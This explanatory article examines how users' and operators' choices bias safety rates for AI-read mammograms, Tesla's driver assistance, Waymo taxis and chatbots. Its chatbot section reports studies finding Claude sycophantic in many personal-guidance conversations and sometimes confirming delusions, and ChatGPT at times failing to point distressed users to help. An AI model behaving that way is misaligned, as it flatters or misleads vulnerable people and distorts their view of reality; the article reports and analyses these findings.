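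The tag could also make radiologists less careful. In the experiment that Hall describes, AI's mistakes led radiologists to miss cancers they would have caught alone. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the group with AI, and 25 among the 107,164 in the group without. The rate was lower with AI, but the difference is only just distinguishable from chance and isn't adjusted for who read the images. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists would have missed about one more cancer per 10,000 tagged examinations, far fewer than the alerts seem to have helped them catch.

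Radiologists using AI spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. The difference doesn't show how much time the tag saved, because tagged examinations are easier anyway and Vara could not measure reading times in other software.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations in the group with AI. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This approach resembles the chest X-ray experiment's recommendation to leave some cases entirely to the AI. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases in the same way, and they might work differently if they saw only difficult cases.

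### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their images read with or without AI, so radiologists could not move difficult cases from one group to the other. The trial enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

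Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This was a 29% increase (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

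PRAIM's 17.6% is well within MASAI's interval, so the two studies are compatible. But this doesn't show that the correction in PRAIM worked, because the studies used different AI systems, in different ways, on women of different ages. PRAIM's estimate would also have been compatible with MASAI's if it had been biased by 10 points in either direction. In another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI read every examination, so readers didn't choose when to use it. Detection rose by 9.5%, but a smaller share of recalled women had cancer.

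Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of the non-randomised evidence, including PRAIM, as very low, partly because radiologists who opted for AI may differ systematically from those who did not. The adjustment for reader sets largely addresses that objection. The more serious objection is that the same radiologist may choose differently for different cases. Ciurescu and colleagues also argue that non-randomised studies show larger gains, as one would expect if they were biased. But their combined estimate for those studies is a 22% rise, which is smaller than MASAI's 29%. It exceeds only the 13% they get by pooling MASAI with two quite different trials, and they advise readers not to use that figure.

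Finding more cancers at screening is useful mainly if fewer turn up later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives MASAI's final results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (93 cases). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The results support the conclusion that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the margin the trial was designed to test.

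Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%:

**sensitivity with AI = 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%**

This rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Finding harmless cancers at screening would also raise sensitivity, but that explanation is less likely because Gommers and colleagues found the improvement for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

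Eisemann and colleagues planned to count PRAIM's interval cancers after two to three years, but no results appear to be available as of December 2026. The interval cancer counts will need the same correction as the first results. Women whose examinations the AI tagged as normal probably have fewer interval cancers whether or not AI is used, and they make up more of the AI group, so a raw comparison would make AI look better than it is. The follow-up could also show how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected had marked early signs of cancer.

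A larger trial could settle whether AI reduces interval cancers, since there were only 175 in the MASAI trial. England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

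## Crash rates of driver assistance

Drivers choose when to let a car steer and brake for them, and like the German radiologists, they tend to use automation on easier cases. Tesla's safety reports for 2018 to 2021 showed 43% fewer crashes per mile with its Autopilot system on than with it off. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated that most of this difference came from the roads on which people used Autopilot, and that the difference on comparable roads was about 10%. Tesla's newer system still has far fewer crashes than manual driving on the same types of road, but Tesla can't separate the system's effect from differences in weather, traffic and time of day.

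### Who is driving

Engineers grade driving automation by how it divides responsibility between the driver and the car. In a Level 2 system, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system designed mainly for motorways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2, although it handles junctions, roundabouts and traffic lights as well. A Level 4 car, such as the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo, needs no driver within a defined area and set of conditions.

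Most Teslas also have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, which stay on when a person is driving. "Manual" driving in the figures below therefore includes some automatic help if the car is a recent Tesla.

With Level 2 systems, the driver's choices affect both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. Someone who uses Autopilot for forty miles of motorway and then drives the last two miles through town manually adds forty easy miles to Autopilot's record and two hard ones to the manual record.

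### Goodall's correction

Tesla's quarterly reports gave the average miles between crashes, but not the number of crashes or the total miles driven. To adjust for road type, Goodall had to use separate sources to find out where people used Autopilot and how much riskier other roads were.

Goodall took unpublished figures on road use from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that recorded everyday driving in 25 Teslas, mostly around Boston. Roads with a speed limit of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles. Goodall took crash risk by road type from a national study that recorded about 3,500 drivers in their own cars from 2012 to 2014. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on non-freeway roads as on freeways.

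If the crash rate on fast roads is 1 and the rate on other roads is 2.01, with or without Autopilot, the averages are:

**with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07**

**without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71**

Even if Autopilot made no difference, its crash rate would be expected to be 37% lower than the manual rate because of the mix of roads (1.07 ÷ 1.71 ≈ 0.63). The rate Tesla reported was 43% lower, or 0.57 times the manual rate. After adjusting for the mix of roads, the Autopilot rate is about 10% lower (0.57 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.9).

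Goodall adjusted both rates, quarter by quarter, to what they would be on the national mix of roads. In early 2021, this raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, but the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving was already close to the national mix. Over the 11 quarters, Autopilot's adjusted rate ranged from 32% below the manual rate to 9% above it. Without crash counts from Tesla, nobody can say how much of that variation was chance.

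The result depends heavily on Goodall's ratio of 2.01, which covers a broader group of severe and police-reportable crashes than Tesla's count of crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. In the national study, airbag crashes were about as common on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26). Using those rates would remove the whole correction, but they come from only about nine crashes. Tesla's own figures for 2025, which are far more precise, show that manual drivers had airbag-type crashes about 3.5 times as often per mile off the highway as on it. With that ratio, the mix of roads would predict a gap of more than 43%, and Autopilot's advantage would disappear. This is only a rough check because the two sources define fast roads differently, but it suggests that Goodall did not correct too much.

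Goodall also estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be about 11% higher if its owners had the same age distribution as all American drivers. This adjustment affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars, but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall assumed the same driver ages for both.

Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot on a given road. Goodall notes that they often switch it off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely, and that some driving features don't work in rain or snow. Even the remaining 10% could therefore come partly from easier driving.

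### Tesla's evidence for European regulators

FSD is a harder case, because people use it on every type of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence submitted for approval in Europe, compares FSD with manual driving on four types of road in North America. The figures cover January to October 2025 and count major collisions, those in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deployed. The manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features, and the bottom row is calculated from Tesla's totals.

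| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector (busier town roads) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
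| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

On non-highway roads, the rate of major collisions was 40% to 69% lower with FSD. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even on local roads, where FSD had only 49 major collisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 55% lower.

By Goodall's reasoning, road mix explains part of FSD's 61% advantage, but much less than it did for Autopilot. If FSD had matched manual driving's collision rate on each type of road, its overall rate would have been 22% lower than the manual rate, and it would have had about 752 major collisions. It actually had 382, or 49% fewer.

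It is unclear how else FSD miles differ from manual miles on the same type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it can't currently control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation across its fleet, and that these may influence when drivers turn the system on. It describes the results as associations, not as estimates from a randomised experiment.

Suppose that on one type of road, 20% of manual miles are in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun, where crashes are five times as common. If FSD had no effect on crash risk but drivers never used it in those conditions, its crash rate would still be 44% lower than the manual rate. If 5% of FSD miles were in those conditions, it would be 33% lower. Drivers' choice of conditions could therefore explain much of the remaining gap, but explaining all of it would take very strong avoidance or some other difference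 between the groups.

Tesla counts FSD miles only from cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer, but it defines the manual group only by active safety features, which suggests that this group also includes older cars. A fairer comparison would count manual miles only from Hardware 4 cars.

Some of Tesla's other results are hard to accept as reported, including its finding that minor collisions during highway lane changes were 99% less common with FSD. A manual lane change may be a swerve to avoid a crash, while FSD can wait for a gap, and the driver can take over if a manoeuvre starts to look dangerous. Tesla also recorded more highway lane changes by FSD than by manual drivers, although manual drivers covered about seven times as many highway miles in October. Unless Tesla used only a sample of the manual lane changes, the two groups probably contain different kinds of events.

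### The same fleet or the average American car?

Tesla's best-known claims compare its drivers with the average American driver. In its public safety report, for example, it has said that drivers using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions. But Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because the same sensors and reporting system record both groups.

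That argument is sound on measurement, because a comparison within the fleet uses one definition of a crash and avoids much of the difference between vehicles. But drivers still choose when to use FSD, so identical cars driven with and without it can be on very different roads and in very different weather.

The national comparison has more problems. Tesla calculated the national crash rate from the miles driven by all American vehicles and an estimate of how many vehicles were in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger car had to be towed. It chose this crash estimate because other federal data cover mostly minor crashes or only fatal ones. The federal data don't separate highway driving from other driving the way Tesla does, so Tesla assumed that crash rates on the two types of road differed by as much for all vehicles as for manually driven Teslas.

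A car can need towing without an airbag going off. The national count therefore includes milder crashes than Tesla's own, which makes Tesla look safer. US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. The letter draws on a Reuters investigation from May 2026, which also found that Tesla had compared its cars with a much older national fleet. People don't report every crash to the police, which may lower the national count and make Tesla look less safe, but this is less likely to matter for crashes that leave a car undrivable.

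Tesla's evidence for Europe shows how much the age of the comparison cars matters. It includes early Teslas without active safety features, which Tesla considers representative of the average car on the road. Cars using FSD drove about 5.0 million miles per major collision. The table compares this with three figures for manual driving, calculated from Tesla's counts.

| Manual driving used for comparison | Million miles per major collision | FSD's distance as a multiple |
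|---|---|---|
| Early Teslas without active safety features | 0.85 | 5.9 |
| Teslas with active safety features | 1.97 | 2.5 |
| The same, on FSD's mix of roads | 2.54 | 2.0 |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappears when the comparison cars have active safety features. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* made the same point in November 2025 about Tesla's public highway figures. FSD cars drove 8.9 million miles per major collision, which is 5.9 times the estimated national average but only 1.8 times the distance for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The second comparison is more relevant to a buyer deciding whether to switch FSD on, but it still assumes that the miles are comparable.

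Koopman also noticed that early Teslas drove 776,000 non-highway miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for the supposed national average. If these Teslas were representative of the average vehicle, they should crash about as often. Tesla owners may drive more safely or in safer places, or the two sources may count different crashes. In any of these cases, comparing FSD with the national average overstates FSD's safety benefit.

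### Which biases come from choice?

Tesla could fix the mismatches in its data by changing its comparison group or its definition of a crash, but drivers' choices about using driver assistance affect even a comparison between identical cars.

| Problem | Source | Does it affect FSD against manual driving in Teslas? |
|---|---|---|
| FSD used on safer roads | Choice | Yes, but Tesla can adjust for road type |
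| FSD used in easier weather and traffic | Choice | Yes |
| FSD users are different drivers | Choice | Yes |
| Driver switches FSD off before a crash | Choice, combined with a counting rule | Yes |
| Airbag crashes compared with tow-away crashes | Mismatched definitions | No |
| New cars compared with old ones | Mismatched vehicles | Partly, if the manual group has older Teslas |
| Severe crashes destroy the car's data connection | Missing data | Only if it happens more often in one group |

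Koopman argues that people who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers or live in wealthier areas with better roads. This would be selection on levels, since these drivers would crash less even without FSD. Selection could also make FSD look worse. Koopman cites anecdotal evidence that some people use it to drive home drunk, which would shift dangerous trips from the manual driving record to FSD's.

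The roads may also differ more than Tesla's categories suggest. Koopman objected that Tesla's public report defined highways vaguely, even though fatality rates on rural state highways can be several times those on interstates. The highway category in Tesla's European evidence is clearer, because it covers only limited-access roads. But the arterial category, where FSD's apparent advantage is largest, could still combine quite different roads.

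Unrecorded crashes are a much bigger problem for Tesla's comparison with national data than for the comparison within its fleet. The senators and Koopman both note that a severe crash can stop a Tesla from sending data, so that the company never records it automatically. If this happens in the same share of crashes with and without FSD, both crash rates are too low by the same proportion and their ratio doesn't change. National data don't depend on a working connection, so the missing crashes would make Tesla's rate look too low in comparison.

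### Five seconds or thirty?

A driver who sees a crash coming will usually grab the wheel or brake, which turns the system off. Counting only crashes with FSD active at impact would miss many of its failures. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, which it says gives drivers time to recognise a hazard and take control.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, uses a thirty-second window in its reporting rule. Suppose FSD enters the wrong lane at roadworks, and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting a barrier. Under Tesla's rule this counts as a manual crash, but NHTSA requires a report that links it to the system. Koopman thinks a longer window would reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed, because drivers can take well over five seconds to respond to something unexpected.

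A longer window also includes crashes unrelated to FSD. For example, a driver might switch FSD off to leave a motorway, then run a red light and crash twenty seconds later. If the crash count includes crashes in those extra seconds, the mileage should include the miles driven in them, or FSD's crash rate will be too high.

The effect depends on how many crashes fall between the two limits, which Tesla hasn't published. If the longer window added 20% to FSD's 382 major collisions, FSD's advantage after adjusting for roads would fall from 49% to 39%. The count would have to nearly double to remove the advantage. The choice of window is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but together with easier conditions and safer drivers, it could explain a lot of it.

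Koopman concluded that readers could learn nothing useful about FSD's safety in practice from Tesla's public report, and that FSD might even prove more dangerous in a fair comparison. The European evidence is better because it separates four types of road and gives crash counts. A crash rate roughly half as high on comparable roads could reflect a real benefit of that size or a much smaller one. Any benefit would come from the car and its supervising driver together, since the driver corrects some of the system's mistakes.

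### What regulators know

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve Level 2 or higher automation and meet certain thresholds. Early versions required reports of any physical contact involving a Level 4 car, but an amendment in June 2025 moved the thresholds closer to those for police reports (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Counts from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

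The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how many miles those cars drive, so regulators can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone. According to the senators, NHTSA recently described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare safety records. The senators want the order to require companies to report mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether NHTSA had checked Tesla's figures or its five-second rule.

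Tesla also withholds details that other companies publish. The senators write that it is the only company to redact them regularly, on the grounds that they are confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same problem in November. Federal filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged in three more deadly crashes, but the redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

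Critics can also misread crash counts when they lack mileage. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 536 highway and 414 non-highway crashes with airbag deployments in NHTSA's data for January to September 2026, up 160% and 186% from a year earlier. But use of FSD has also grown fast. In Tesla's European evidence, miles driven with FSD on Hardware 4 cars rose about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, so a large rise in crashes the following year doesn't by itself mean the system got worse.

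Motorhead also reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the 2025 collision rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate by about 7%. When people use the system for a larger share of difficult miles, it can look less safe even if it performs just as well on every road. This bias is the opposite of the one in the Autopilot figures.

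Tesla has also made some of the disputed claims to European regulators. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of correspondence with officials in Sweden and the Netherlands. In a slide presented to regulators, Tesla claimed that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. In the presentation sent to Sweden, it also claimed that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a fuller summary of the Reuters story. That number is about four-fifths of US road deaths in 2024. The estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

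The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than a year of testing. It told Reuters that it ran its own tests on tracks and public roads and doesn't base decisions on marketing or outside statistics. Tesla says that RDW took part in a months-long audit of its North American collision data, but RDW did not tell Reuters whether it had checked the US statistics. Even if an audit confirmed that Tesla assigned each crash to the right group, the groups would not be comparable if drivers chose FSD for easier trips.

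### Driverless taxis

Passengers in a Waymo taxi can't take over the driving when the road gets difficult, so the car's crash rate covers the hard parts of a trip as well as the easy ones. This removes one important source of bias, but the company still chooses which cities and streets to serve, and in what weather.

Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They left freeways out of the human figures because the taxis didn't use them during that period. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower. Its taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

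Driverless car companies had to report even very minor contacts, while people don't tell the police about more than half of their crashes. To make the crash definitions match, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' Level 4 cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They decided that 22% were definitely or possibly reportable. These judgments are subjective, but for each incident, either at least two of the three researchers agreed or all three discussed it.

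The study could not match the time of day, and crash risk also varies widely between streets in the same city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a driverless fleet's expansion in San Francisco. Human drivers had a lower crash rate in the fleet's early testing areas than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense, crash-prone areas, and the expected human crash rate for its mix of streets was over 30% above the county average. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore have looked safer than the county average at first and less safe later.

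An operator's choice of area can therefore make a driverless service look safer or more dangerous than it is. Researchers can correct for this more easily than for a driver's choices, if the company discloses where its cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage for small squares on a map, so outsiders can work out how often human drivers crash in the same places.

A person may take over a driverless car when it runs into difficulty. Motorhead found five crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in which a remote operator was driving, and in four of them the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in all five. Excluding these crashes would make the system look safer than it is, but counting them without comment hides that a person was in control.

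### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful step would be for Tesla to publish miles and crashes for both FSD and manual driving, broken down by place, hour, road type and car model. Outside researchers could then add weather and traffic records. They would also need crash counts for several time windows, with airbag and tow-away crashes counted separately. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, told Reuters that Tesla should give universities its raw data to check independently before it makes safety claims.

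Researchers could compare trips by the same driver, in the same car and on the same stretch of road, with FSD on some days and off on others. This would remove lasting differences between people who use FSD and people who don't. Tiredness or rain may still affect a driver's choice on a particular day, but researchers could partly account for such reasons using weather records and the time of the trip.

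Better still, Tesla could offer free access to FSD to a random group of owners who don't have it, and compare their major collisions with those of a group not offered it. The comparison would include all major collisions, whether or not FSD was on, so there would be no need to decide which miles or crashes to attribute to FSD, and the dispute over five or thirty seconds would no longer matter. It would measure the effect of offering FSD, which a regulator considering approval would also want to know.

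Such a trial would have to be large because major collisions are rare. Tesla's figures imply that a manually driven car covers about 10,000 miles a year and has about a 0.5% chance of a major collision in that time. If the group offered FSD used it for 30% of its miles, spread across the same conditions as its other driving, and FSD halved collisions on those miles, the group's total collisions would fall by 15%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take roughly 130,000 cars in each group for a year, which is feasible for Tesla because it has more than three million cars in the United States.

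## Rates of harmful chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies also publish safety rates, but per user, conversation or message instead of per mile. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning. A study of Claude conversations from December 2025 found that 0.076% could severely distort someone's view of reality. The first rate mainly describes ChatGPT's users, while the second depends on how Claude behaves as well as who talks to it and what they ask.

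### What OpenAI counted

The table shows the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users the company announced earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
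|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows don't add up to a total.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations, checked them with clinicians, and used an automated system to flag possible cases. It calls the results initial estimates and acknowledges that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms. Because real cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimate. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users express suicidal plans. A detector that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else will flag 150 people, 50% more than the true number. Missed cases could also make the 1.2 million too low, and OpenAI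 did not publish its system's error rates.

The 1.2 million figure counts people in distress, whether ChatGPT directed them to a helpline or gave them a dangerous answer, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. ABC7 News reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, which would mean about 108,000 people a week. But the 9% appears to come from a test in which the new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use.

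OpenAI published only relative changes for real conversations. Its update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, cut inadequate responses about psychosis and mania by 65% in real use. On the hard test, they fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. The reported improvement therefore also depends on which conversations the company measures.

### What Claude's logs show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and other institutions, looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what people went on to do, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from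 none to severe.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, which on its own makes the rates slightly too low. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier could rate every severe case as moderate and still meet it.

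The most common severe problem was the potential to distort reality, where Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, in about one conversation in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. Including moderate cases, the rate of potential disempowerment was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% in health, and under 1% in software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so Claude's overall rate depends heavily on how many programmers use it. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if the rate in conversations about relationships stayed the same.

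The 0.076% for severe reality distortion and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania measure different things, though the numbers are close. OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms during a week, regardless of how ChatGPT responded. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a million conversations from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, the company found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. Claude was sycophantic (it agreed too readily or praised too much) in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for advice on relationships and 38% for advice on spirituality.

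Anthropic gives two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice. People argue with Claude more often there (in 21% of conversations, against 15% elsewhere), and Claude is more often sycophantic when they do (18% of the time, against 9% when they don't). But the difference in how often people argue explains very little of the gap. If sycophancy depended only on whether people argue, the rate would be about 11% for relationships and 10% elsewhere. The rest must come from something else about these conversations, perhaps that Claude gets only one person's account of a quarrel.

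### A trend from conversations that users rated

Sharma and colleagues also found that potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. The trend across all conversations may differ.

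A better model could produce such a rise just by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 100 disempowering conversations a month and 1,900 others, mostly to report wrong answers. The disempowering share is 5%. If the model improves and the other ratings fall by half, the share rises to 9.5%, although there are no more disempowering conversations than before. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that people may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

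High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within them, so a change in topics can't explain the whole trend. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months instead of jumping at the release, so the researchers don't attribute it to the models alone.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment, and to conversations where the transcript showed that they had adopted a false belief. User complaints are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm, since people who have been misled may not know it.

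### How the rate moves when the model doesn't

An invented chatbot gives a harmful answer in 10% of conversations with vulnerable people and 0.1% of conversations with everyone else. If v is the share of conversations with vulnerable people, its overall rate is:

**harmful rate = v × 10% + (1 − v) × 0.1%**

| What happens | Share with vulnerable people | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0.20% |
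| Half of the vulnerable users leave | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Vulnerable users arrive from a rival | 3% | 0.40% |
| They arrive, and the company halves both failure rates | 3% | 0.20% |

The model is the same in the first three rows, but the rate of harmful conversations more than doubles between the second and the third. In the last row, the company has halved that rate for every kind of user, but the overall rate is no better.

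Companies influence who uses their chatbots. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, while OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so the two would probably report different rates of harmful conversations even if their models behaved identically. A model's manner can also attract particular people. If a warmer chatbot draws in lonely users, their presence is partly an effect of the company's design, and a researcher who adjusts fully for users' loneliness would miss that effect. But the same people might have been just as lonely, and at greater risk, with another chatbot or with none.

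### Users, conversations or messages?

The choice of exposure can change which of two chatbots looks safer. In this invented example, each chatbot has 1,000 users in a week.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Messages | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Users with a harmful conversation | 10 (1.0%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| Harmful conversations | 10 (0.5%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Harmful messages | 20 (0.2%) | 150 (0.3%) |

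Chatbot A is safer per user and per message, but chatbot B is safer per conversation. B's users talk to it five times as often, mostly about harmless things, which lowers its rate of harmful conversations. But its harmful conversations last longer, which raises its rate of harm per message.

OpenAI's figures show a milder version of this. Similar shares of users show signs of suicidal planning and emotional attachment, but more messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts than of attachment. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, because the suicide figure counts implicit signs for messages but not for users.

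A rate per user is the most relevant to public health because it counts people, but it depends on the length of the period. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week and they are always the same people, the share over a year is also 0.15%. If every user instead has an independent 0.15% chance each week, the share over a year is about 7.5%. A rate per conversation is closer to the risk that a particular chat goes wrong, but a company can lower it without making anyone safer, for example by adding the chatbot to a search box where people ask about the weather.

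### One model for two sets of users

Anthropic sells two products, Fable and Mythos, that share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and it selects who can use Mythos. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which lacks the safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

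Their incident rates would differ because of both the users and the safeguards. Suppose the general public makes 100 dangerous requests per million conversations, approved organisations make 5, and safeguards stop 90% of these requests.

| Invented incidents per million conversations | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 10 (Fable) | 100 |
| Approved organisations | 0.5 | 5 (Mythos) |

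Anthropic would see only the 10 for Fable and the 5 for Mythos. Mythos would look twice as safe as Fable, even though removing the safeguards makes incidents ten times as common in either group. If the company counted suspicious conversations instead of actual misuse, Mythos could look less safe than Fable, because a vaccine researcher may ask about dangerous viruses all day.

When Anthropic released an earlier version of the pair, it tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the model was the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's tendencies but not for incident rates, which also depend on the instructions the model is given. Anthropic found that these models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions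 that Claude gets on its website. An app that used the same model with other instructions could have a quite different rate.

### Fixed tests

Giving every model the same conversations keeps differences between users from affecting the comparison. Anthropic did this with conversations about suicide and self-harm in December 2025, without the website's standing instructions.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
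|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer invented conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

These tests can identify which model behaves better on a given set of conversations, but the answer depends on the set. The two newer models look equally good on single messages, while Opus 4.5 is 18 points ahead on real conversations that an older model had started. None of the scores is the share of appropriate responses in everyday use. Calculating that share would require knowing how often each kind of conversation occurs.

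The choice of conversations can also favour one model. In its 2026 work on personal guidance, Anthropic tested new models on conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic, and found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. Some of this improvement may come from how the conversations were chosen, because two equally good models can fail in different conversations, and a test built from one model's failures makes the other look better.

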